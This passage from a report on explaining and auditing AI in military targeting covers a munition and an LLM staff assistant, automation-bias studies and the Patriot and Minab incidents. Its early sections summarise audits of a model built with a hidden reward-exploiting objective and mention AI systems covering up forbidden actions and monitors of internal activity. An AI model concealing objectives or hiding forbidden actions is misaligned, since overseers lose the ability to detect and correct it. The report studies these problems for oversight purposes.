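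A ministry that rents its assistant through a supplier's interface is in the same position as the fourth team. One test with four teams cannot show how large the disadvantage is, but it is a reason for a purchase contract to give the reviewers access to the weights and training records.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model's internals and found that a feature for the reward models' biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same text outside a dialogue. One of the model's planted habits was to add an unrequested verse about its own poem. Suppressing the group of related features lowered the chance of this from about 48 to 12 per cent. The objective had become part of how the model behaved as an assistant, even in conversations unrelated to it. An auditor could look for other features that are active in every conversation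 without knowing in advance what they might be.

The three successful teams had the training data, and Anthropic notes that interpretability tools had helped in earlier experiments by leading auditors back to that data. A planted flaw might come from very few training examples, or from examples the supplier will not share. Anthropic therefore repeated the game with auditors without access to the data. Those with the activity-to-text method found the hidden motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for those without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

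That is a large relative improvement, but the success rate is still low. As with image models, an audit that found nothing would barely lower a reviewer's estimate of the risk. The test model was also deliberately built so that one motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An objective that affected only proposals about one village would leave far fewer traces.

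Shone and Dunlap took a model that had been trained further and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They found that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. An armed force that adds its own training to a public model has both versions and can make the comparison itself.

### The turn away from complete explanation

In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work of direct practical use, measuring its progress by experiment. A year later Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside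 basic research on how models represent and generalise what they learn.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need ways to monitor internal activity. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. He writes that investigating such incidents often depends on identifying which factors in the context drove a model's decisions. The staff officer is asking the same kind of question about the dairy, but with much less time and expertise.

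Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, reports that Anthropic does not yet consider monitors that inspect internal activity reliable enough to serve as a main safeguard. They can still catch problems that reading the outputs would miss. In case B, such a monitor could flag proposals for closer checking, but the staff should not treat the absence of a flag as approval.

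Some researchers are more hopeful about full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. His working hypothesis is that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of weights, and that large numbers of AI agents could run the experiments needed to study them. If he is right, the replacement models and autoencoders may be unnecessary. But even if most neurons were understood individually, analysts would still have to explain how thousands of them combined to put a particular building on a target list.

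For a weapons review, the two laboratories' priorities matter more than any single result. The laboratories have better access to their own models than any ministry is likely to get, yet neither is relying on a complete mechanistic account in the near future. A military rule that required such an account of the assistant would amount to a ban on it. Militaries could instead require logs, tests and monitors with known error rates, a standard that would be demanding but possible to meet.

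### "Why is this building on the list?"

The staff officer can check the sources today if the system records everything the assistant received, including the reports, the standing instructions and the request with the remark about the dairy. The officer can open the intercepted call and see whether it supports the claim. The caller may have mentioned only "the dairy road", which is three kilometres long. The officer can also see what was missing, such as last week's report that a family had moved in, but cannot tell from the record which of the 40 reports affected the assistant's answer.

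The officer can check whether lorries really come at night and whether this suggests a workshop, but not whether the lorries had anything to do with the assistant's proposal. The facts about the building matter more for the duty to verify the target. Whether the dairy is a military objective depends on whether it is a drone workshop, not on how the assistant arrived at its proposal or how faithfully it explains its reasoning.

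The second point matters because staff may treat the assistant as an independent source. One officer suspects the dairy and says so in a request. The assistant then proposes the dairy, with reasons, and a second officer takes the proposal as confirmation. The file now appears to contain two independent judgments, although the second repeats the first officer's suspicion.

The officer cannot check the computation. No published method can trace how a model produced a proposal from 40 reports in the time a staff has, and most staffs have no access to the model's internals. If the force runs an open-weight model, its analysts could apply a probe or read translations of the model's internal activity at a few positions, but the results would be leads that need confirmation.

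There is a cheaper test that works from the outside. According to Sina, Anthropic's own investigators change the context and run the model again to find out what caused a behaviour. The staff can do the same by removing one item at a time and counting how often the dairy still appears. They need several runs for each version, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. The results might look like these invented ones:

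| What the staff removed | Runs that listed the dairy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 of 20 |
| Intercepted call | 17 of 20 |
| Report of lorries at night | 16 of 20 |
| Both of these reports | 15 of 20 |
| Officer's remark | 5 of 20 |

The differences between 15 and 18 could easily be chance, but the fall to 5 could not. The assistant usually still proposes the dairy when the two reports it cites are removed, but usually does not when the staff remove the remark, which it never mentions. The staff removed both reports together because either one might have been enough alone, in which case removing one at a time would not have revealed their effect. The test takes 100 runs, which software could do while the officer reads the reports.

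The test shows which inputs mattered but not how the model used them, and the results apply only to this request and this version of the model. The test could also miss an influence from the model's training, because editing the prompt does not remove it. With results like these, the officer should treat the proposal as the first officer's suspicion and look for evidence about the dairy that does not come from the assistant.

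## Passing the knowledge to commanders and operators

Testers may know that the munition in case A mistakes 8 per cent of lorries with cranes for radar vehicles, yet a commander may still send it over a construction depot. The finding can be lost in several ways. Someone may average it with the results for ordinary lorries, so that the commander sees only a combined error rate of 0.5 per cent. An engineer may write "degraded precision on out-of-distribution vehicle classes", which is accurate but does not help someone looking at an aerial photograph. Or the commander may read a clear warning during training but have forgotten it eight months later.

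### Five forms and what they demand

Armed forces can pass on what they know about a system in at least five forms. The times below are rough estimates.

| Form | Time for the user | Skill it takes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of use | Minutes | Recognising the listed conditions | Nobody listed the condition that matters |
| Error rates by condition | Minutes, plus a calculation for each area | Simple arithmetic and a count of what is in the area | Exact-looking figures may rest on few trials |
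| Confidence display | Seconds per target | Knowing how often a given score is right | 0.94 looks like a 94 per cent chance |
| Explanation of one output | Seconds to minutes per target | Judging whether the reason is sound and true of the system | A plausible reason may be false |
| Training with deliberate failures | Hours or days, repeated after updates | Instructors who can reproduce real faults | Staged faults may differ from real ones |

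The commander in case A decides before launch, so limits of use and error rates are the most useful information for that decision. A confidence display or an explanation of a single output helps only someone watching at the time, such as an operator with a few seconds to call off a dive. The staff in case B may have several minutes for each proposal.

Raw confidence scores need to be put into plain terms before they reach commanders and operators. Testers could replace a score of 0.94 with a count from their trials, such as "88 of 100 vehicles with this score were radar vehicles". But the count depends on the mix of vehicles in the trials. On a road with ten times as many lorries per radar vehicle as in the trials, the 12 false matches would become 120, and only 88 of 208 vehicles with that score, or 42 per cent, would be radar vehicles.

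Training takes the most time, and policy already requires it in general terms. The argument for including deliberate failures is that people stop checking a machine that is always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people followed automation into more errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has watched 200 perfect simulated flights has mostly practised agreeing with the system. In the next flight, instructors can include an object that the system misidentifies, such as a lorry with a crane. They would also need to run sessions with realistic failure rates, or operators might learn to reject correct matches.

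### Whether explanations improve decisions

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a website for the programme's software. In its early slides, DARPA described the user it hoped for as someone who could say "I know when you fail" and "I know when to trust you".

Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later set of DARPA slides, that some 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, about 10,800 of them without supervision. Participants preferred AI that explained its decisions, but that preference is not evidence that the explanations improved anyone's decisions. Explanations improved participants' performance only if the task was hard enough, helped more when the AI was wrong, and could hinder participants if they took too much effort to interpret. Turek gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear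 how large the benefit was.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

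Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people judged hotel reviews and identified birds, with the same design and an equally accurate AI for both tasks. Some people also saw how accurate the AI was on that type of case, much like an error rate by condition.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
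| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. If so, an operator who can recognise a radar vehicle on the video feed could improve the munition's performance in case A, while one who sees only a blur would probably make it worse.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since automated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, restricting it to generative AI, the kind in case B. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and shows the same overall pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed the comparison). Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

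That finding is exploratory, and other features of the experiments might account for it. It also doesn't show whether people judged the proposals better or only trusted the assistant more. Suppose 90 per cent of an assistant's proposals are right, and an officer working alone judges 70 per cent of proposals correctly. If the officer accepts every proposal because the explanations are fluent, the officer's accuracy rises to 90 per cent, but the officer catches none of the assistant's mistakes. For target selection, researchers would need to report separately how often people accepted wrong proposals and how often they rejected right ones.

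Earlier experiments did find that explanations can increase misplaced trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises work in which people given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. The assistant in case B instead attaches a justification to every proposal. A safer design might show the source reports first and the justification only after the officer has recorded a view.

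### Automation bias in a military task

Few experiments on automation bias use a military task. One is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

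How often people switched answers after AI advice varied with their background in AI, a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore leave officers more dependent on AI than no course would. But the rates include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they measure reliance and only partly bias. The experiment also compared people whose backgrounds already differed, so it did not test the effect of a course.

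Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. On the easier trials, where people could check the aircraft for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the other group. These estimates adjust for age, sex, AI background and other differences.

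The difference is large, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers think West Point's training may explain it, yet AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The researchers report that both groups rejected right advice about equally often. Their trial counts suggest that this comparison includes people who had agreed with the advice from the start, so it is weak evidence about distrust.

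Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The matched members of the public hardly reacted to the description. This suggests that military readers take notice of test results, which is encouraging for anyone who includes them in a statement for commanders. But the "extensively tested" adviser in this experiment was right no more often than the other, so readers may trust a claim about testing whether or not it is justified.

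Neither experiment can show how officers behave under pressure. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey, for a small amount of course credit. They weren't tired, no superior was waiting for an answer, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They also hadn't spent months using one system, which could make an officer either complacent or more alert to its faults. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that some civilian findings about people and robots will not transfer to war, where injury, sensory impairment and mental exhaustion change behaviour and a team's leader may be killed. They add that commanders with different priorities may draw very different conclusions from the same information. Pressure could therefore increase or reduce automation bias, and armed forces would have to measure the effect in long exercises with serving officers.

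The aircraft task also tested only whether people act on bad advice. In case B, the more dangerous mistake may be a summary that leaves out the family living upstairs. The staff would then have no advice to question, and neither experiment measured how often people notice an omission.

### A one-page statement for case A

On this evidence, the commander in case A should get a short list of conditions and error rates, with no general assurance that the munition is reliable. All the details in the table below are invented. Its last column would help the legal reviewer more than the commander.

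| Heading | What the commander reads | What the line rests on |
|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Vehicles that look like air-defence radar vehicles. It uses a camera only. It does not detect radar signals or check for people nearby. | Design documents and testing |
| Test conditions | Open desert, clear daylight, 40 sites. Valid for model version 3.2 only. | Testing |
| Radars it finds | 90 in 100 in the open. 30 in 100 under camouflage netting. | Testing |
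| Lorries it mistakes for radars | Ordinary lorries: 2 in 1,000 (possibly 6). Lorries with cranes: 80 in 1,000 (possibly 120). Any lorry in dust or low sun: 50 in 1,000 (possibly 90). | Testing |
| What defeats it | Netting hides radars. Inflatable decoys attract it 9 times in 10. | Testing |
| Similar objects | Seems to react to any tall metal frame on a vehicle. Treat drilling rigs like cranes. | Interpretability, then a trial to confirm |
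| Reliance on the ground | No sign that it reacts to the ground instead of the vehicle. The check misses about 4 such faults in 10. | Interpretability |
| Hidden triggers | A search found no planted mark that changes its behaviour. It cannot rule one out. | Interpretability and data records |
| When not to use it | In haze or after dusk. Near construction depots, quarries or ports. Over snow, where nobody has tested it. | Testing, or the lack of it |
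| Faults in flight | No warning if the lens is dirty. If the link fails, it flies on for 10 minutes, then dives into the ground. | Testing |

For an attack in open desert by day, the commander could manage with only the lines of the statement that are based on testing. The three lines that need interpretability become important when the enemy or the terrain presents something the testers did not try. If nobody has done the interpretability work, those three lines should stay in the statement and read "not known". A commander who has read "not known whether it reacts to the ground" has a reason to ask questions when the enemy starts parking its radars on tarmac.

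Wood would object to relying on such a statement. He argues that in war and medicine, trust between people and machines cannot be reduced to lists of "dos and don'ts", partly because users must often decide quickly and without outside help. This is a good argument against replacing training with a written statement, especially for operators. But a commander may have ten systems to choose from and no time to gain experience with each, so some written summary seems unavoidable.

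### Checking what the reader has understood

A better way to check a commander's understanding is to ask them to predict what the model will do and compare the predictions with what it does. Researchers call this method simulatability. Handing the commander the statement, or having them sign it, does not show that they understood it.

*ConSim* (2025) divides such a test into three phases. The tester explains the task, shows examples with the model's outputs, and then presents new examples with the outputs hidden. In a variant described in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), people see one output and predict how it would change if the input changed. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counts a prediction as right if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. A commander who correctly predicts that the munition will strike a decoy should get credit.

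People are bad at predicting a model's mistakes because they assume it will give the answer they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked people to predict which of two labels an image model would give to a photograph. The 76 people without explanations predicted 85.3 per cent of its correct answers but only 32.5 per cent of its errors. The 66 who saw well-chosen examples and saliency maps predicted more of the errors (44.0 per cent) but fewer of the correct answers (78.9 per cent).

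Explanations raised the overall score from about 50 to 55 per cent, but only because the researchers had deliberately included twice as many errors as correct answers. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time and the same rates applied, explanations would lower the overall score from about 83 to 77 per cent. An armed force should therefore score predictions separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. For a weapon, foreseeing more errors may well be worth some unnecessary caution.

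For case A, an examiner could choose 40 recorded test scenes and ask whether the munition would treat the object in each as a target. In 30 scenes it was right. In the other 10 it missed radars under netting or matched inflatable decoys. The results might look like this:

| Who predicts | Scenes where it was right (30) | Scenes where it was wrong (10) | Total (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who assumes it is never wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |
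| Commander before reading the statement | 28 | 1 | 29 |
| Commander after reading the statement | 27 | 7 | 34 |

A person who knows nothing about the munition's faults can score 30 out of 40, so the middle column matters more than the total. Even in that column, a score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, so ten scenes are too few to certify one commander. The scenes are more useful for testing the statement. If most of 20 officers get the decoy scenes wrong, the line about decoys needs rewriting.

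Asking a commander to predict what the munition will do in single scenes does not test whether they understand its rarer faults. The munition mistakes only 8 per cent of lorries with cranes for radars, so a commander who understands this perfectly would still predict "no match" for every one. The examiner should instead ask for a number, such as how many of 50 lorries with cranes the munition would match. The answer is about 4. A commander who answers "none" may launch it near a construction depot, while one who answers "25" may decide against launching it in other places where it would be useful.

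The test should also include a scene in snow, where the right answer is that nobody knows. The examiner should record how confident the commander is in each answer, because a wrong prediction is more dangerous when the commander is confident in it.

Asking commanders whether they understand the system would be quicker, but their answers may be worthless if the explanation they received is faulty. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each curve. For one group, the highlighting covered all of the part that determined the AI's decision, and for the other three it covered 85, 70 or 55 per cent of that part. After 20 practice trials, the group with full highlighting predicted 69 per cent of the decisions correctly, and the others predicted 62.5,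 54 and 52.5 per cent respectively. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their scores only in the group with fully correct highlighting. Even in that group, only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern the AI used. The participants were online workers looking at artificial curves, so the exact threshold may not apply to officers looking at images. But when explanations were 70 per cent correct, participants did barely better than guessing, even though that figure would sound good in an engineer's report. The exercise took a median of about 12 minutes, short enough to fit into a training course.

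For case B, the examiner can test the officer on the disused dairy. The officer reads the assistant's justification and predicts whether it would still propose the dairy without the first officer's remark. Someone who believes the justification will say yes, but in the invented runs the assistant usually did not propose the dairy without the remark. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a design that would suit this test, in which people make predictions before and after they see a model's own explanation. If the officers' predictions get worse after they read the justifications, the staff should consider hiding the justifications.

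A ministry short of officers might have a language model take the test instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanation, so a high score may reflect what the model could work out by itself. The score also wouldn't show whether a tired officer would remember the explanation.

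## Judging a system during an attack and explaining it afterwards

A commander who understands the one-page statement for the case A munition still has to decide whether it applies on the day of the attack. The statement covers open desert in clear daylight, with model version 3.2. The staff can check the forecast, the map and the version number in a few minutes. Finding out what is parked in the search area takes longer, and that information may be out of date by the time the munition arrives.

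The staff may also find something the statement does not cover, such as farm machinery with tall loading arms. The commander can then ask the testers about it, choose another weapon, or narrow the attack until the gap in knowledge hardly matters.

### Limits as a substitute for understanding

These invented figures show what narrowing an attack can achieve. Suppose there is one civilian lorry per square kilometre at any moment, and a different lorry replaces each one every 15 minutes. According to the statement, the munition mistakes 2 in 1,000 ordinary lorries for radar vehicles, but 50 in 1,000 in dust or low sun.

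| Search area and time | Lorries it could see | False matches at 2 in 1,000 | False matches at 50 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for 60 minutes | 500 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 10 km² for 60 minutes | 50 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 km² for 15 minutes | 20 | 0.04 | 1.0 |

Even if the true error rate is 25 times the commander's estimate, the smallest plan can be expected to produce no more false matches than the largest plan would if the estimate were correct. Each munition strikes only once, so a commander who sends one instead of six also limits mistaken strikes to one, however misleading the tests were.

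These limits make the system less useful militarily, because a smaller search finds fewer radars. They also require the commander to know more about the ground to make up for knowing less about the network. For example, how often the network mistakes lorries for radars doesn't matter in a valley with no lorries, but the commander has to be right that there are none.

Armed forces already rely heavily on such limits. According to the ICRC, they use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or where barriers or similar measures keep civilians out. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time. The ICRC says the spread of loitering munitions is one of the trends that could erode these limits.

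### Supervising a munition in flight

An operator can sometimes spot a failure without knowing anything about the network. Suppose the munition must make a first pass and report its matches before it may attack. It reports two radar vehicles among 40 in a corner where the staff expected none. If all 40 were ordinary lorries and the tested rate applied, two or more false matches would occur only about 3 times in 1,000. Either the enemy has radars there that nobody knew about, or the tested rate does not apply to these lorries. The operator should hold the attack until someone finds out which, since the law requires attackers to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

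Once the munition dives, the operator may have no time to judge the system. Diving from 600 metres at 60 metres per second, the munition reaches the ground in 10 seconds. A one-second video delay, five seconds for the operator to recognise a lorry and one second for the cancel command would leave only three seconds. An operator in charge of six munitions may also be looking at a different screen.

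Supervision also depends on the radio link. The statement for case A leaves out whether the munition can still attack during the 10 minutes it keeps flying after the link fails, so the commander has to ask. If it can, an enemy can remove the operator from the attack by jamming the link. If it can't, jamming prevents the weapon from attacking, which gives armed forces a reason to let it attack without a link. A commander who expects jamming should judge the attack at launch as though nobody will be able to stop it.

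### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the British inquiry's explanation of how this could happen. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's descent met those criteria, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its identification equipment had lost power without warning the crew.

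The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little emphasis on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a limited picture of the airspace. They followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

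In a second incident, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

People had programmed these classification rules, so an engineer with access to the software could read them. Operational tests had already shown that the system could confuse aircraft with missiles, so discovering this did not require interpretability research. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, found that software upgrades had not fully corrected the problem and that the information never reached operator training or procedures. One sentence might have been enough to warn operators that a friendly aircraft descending towards them without identifying itself may appear as an anti-radiation missile.

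The crews saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon does not show why the computer reached its conclusion. A display that listed the reasons, including the missing reply, might have made a crew hesitate if they knew how often friendly aircraft failed to reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

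The board's figures also show how a very low error rate can mislead. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and Patriot units mistakenly shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, and 18 per cent of those were against friendly aircraft. A commander who heard only the rate per sortie would have had little reason to distrust the next alarm. The automation still worked well against the threat it was designed for, since the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended.

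The Patriot incidents are good evidence that a readable mechanism does not by itself give users functional understanding, but readability can still help investigators. After the crash, the British board could compare the Tornado's flight with the programmed criteria and conclude that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. With a neural network, the board would have had to run experiments to find out what had triggered it.

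### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ, and Iranian state media gave a total of 182. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

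A US military investigation preliminarily found that the United States had carried out the strike, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame by early July.

The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reported a satellite analysis showing that a wall separated the two by 2016, and the school had its own website. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that images also show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The information needed to correct the target record had therefore been available for about a decade.

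Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, according to sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings were built into the platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

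AI's role is less certain. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform that runs on software from the American company Palantir. In March, officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. By September, officials involved in the unreleased review were describing a series of preventable failures, including over-reliance on Palantir's AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that cuts to civilian-harm staff reportedly contributed too. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus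 Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). These accounts of the inquiry rely mainly on unnamed officials, and nobody has published the records that could confirm them.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets, according to the Oman Observer's March report. It is not publicly known whether Claude had any role in this strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

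Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true. If the database listed the building as part of a naval base, the software could have processed that record as designed and still recommended a school as a target. The staff would then have relied too much on software that was working properly.

On the present evidence, a mechanistic understanding of a model would probably not have prevented the strike. The staff needed to know when someone had last checked the record. They also needed the functional understanding of whether a recommendation from Maven meant that anyone had rechecked the building. An officer who wrongly assumed it did would have taken an old mistake for a new confirmation. This assessment would change if the Pentagon found that a model had disregarded newer images or left a warning out of a summary, because investigators would then need to know why.

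The pace of the campaign made checking harder. Maven helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. Checking each one for half an hour would have taken more than 500 hours of staff time. Much of that work could have been done before the war, but somebody would still have had to order it.

### What an investigator needs

The British board in the Tornado case had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. Even so, the Defense Science Board wrote that such incidents often leave too little data to establish exactly what failed. For a learned system, investigators would need at least the records below.

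| Record | Case A | Case B | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera frames, position, time | Reports, standing instructions, officers' requests | Investigators cannot separate bad data from a bad model |
| Version | Weights and surrounding software | Weights, software and the supplier's settings | A rerun may test a different model |
| Outputs | Scores for objects it attacked and objects it rejected | Full text of proposals and any written reasoning | Near misses and omissions disappear |
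| Human actions | Limits on the attack, what the operator saw, attempts to cancel | Which sources each officer opened, and who approved | A quick approval looks the same as a careful check |
| Earlier warnings | Test reports and who received them | Alerts about old data and who dismissed them | Blame falls on the last person involved |

In Case A, the munition destroys itself and any records on board, so it has to transmit them first. At one 200-kilobyte image per second, an hour's flight produces 720 megabytes, which may be too much for a weak or jammed link. Designers could prioritize the image, score and position for each match, but investigators would then know less about the vehicles the munition rejected.

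With these records, investigators can rerun the case. One run per image should be enough for the munition, but the assistant in case B needs repeated runs, as in the dairy test. Investigators also need the version in use at the time. A supplier that replaces its models every few months may have withdrawn it, unless the contract requires the supplier to keep it available.

Investigators can then change one thing at a time. Suppose the munition gave a lorry with a crane a score of 0.94 and struck it. If the score falls to 0.20 when they edit out the crane but only to 0.93 when they replace the ground, the crane probably triggered the match.

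Interpretability can help investigators decide what to change when nobody suspects the crane. The log should record the readings of any monitor running during the attack, such as a detector of unfamiliar images or a probe for unsupported claims, and whether the operator could see them. If the detector gave a high reading 20 seconds before impact but the screen did not show it, the fault may lie in the display. The log need not contain the network's internal activity, because investigators can recalculate it from the stored images and weights.

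None of this helps if investigators don't know that a model was involved. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack during the 2019 American raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only years later. The model apparently detected the vehicle correctly, but the detection didn't show whether the people inside were fighters. An inquiry would need to find out whether anyone had treated it as evidence that they were.

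The findings also have to reach other units in time to prevent mistakes. After the Minab strike, analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, according to Cohen. By early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence. Sources said that US Central Command, which was running the war, had also restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. That may justify avoiding a parallel inquiry, but it does not explain why commanders could not receive interim warnings.

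Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides. Without such checks, a force cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

### Why a plausible explanation is weak evidence of cause

After an incident, people know the outcome and look for an explanation that fits it. Suppose investigators in case A think there is a 50 per cent chance that the crane caused the match. They make a saliency map, and it highlights the crane. If the crane was the cause, the map would do this 90 per cent of the time. But cranes have sharp edges, so assume the map would also highlight one 60 per cent of the time when something else was the cause:

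0.50 × 0.90 / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.60) = 60%

The map looks convincing but has raised the probability only from 50 to 60 per cent. Now suppose they edit out the crane and the score collapses. If this would happen 95 per cent of the time when the crane was the cause and 10 per cent of the time when it was not, the result is much stronger evidence:

0.50 × 0.95 / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.10) ≈ 90%

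These rates are invented. Investigators would have to estimate the real ones from cases where the cause is known. The value of an explanation depends on how often it would have appeared even if it were false, and nobody can judge that from how sensible the explanation looks.

The same problem arises if investigators ask the assistant in case B, weeks later, why it proposed the dairy. The assistant will write a new answer, possibly using a different version of the model, and if asked about a building it never proposed, it may justify that one just as sensibly. Investigators can use the answer to choose what to try removing in a rerun, but they should not record it as testimony.

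An incident may not have a single cause. The Tornado inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and changing any one of several could have prevented the engagement. A working reply from the aircraft would have done so, and a short delay in firing probably would have too. An explanation that covered only the classification software could be accurate and still omit most of what needed correcting.

An explanation found after an attack also does not show what the commander knew. If a rerun reveals the problem with cranes a month later, the next commander should receive the warning before launching the munition. But the law judges the earlier commander on the information reasonably available at the time, so investigators need the test reports and warnings as they stood on the day of the attack.

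## Which gaps research could close

In the Patriot and Minab cases, somebody already had much of the missing knowledge, and armed forces failed to pass it on or act on it. Research on AI models would have done little to prevent that. But nobody can yet fully answer most of the eight questions from the weapons review.

| Question | Best available answer | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
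| What do the sensors measure? | Trials at different distances and in different weather | Answered for case A, partly for case B | Trials of case B with more languages and file types |
| What triggers the target profile? | Altered inputs confirm suspected causes, and audits suggest others | Partly answered | How often an audit misses a cause |
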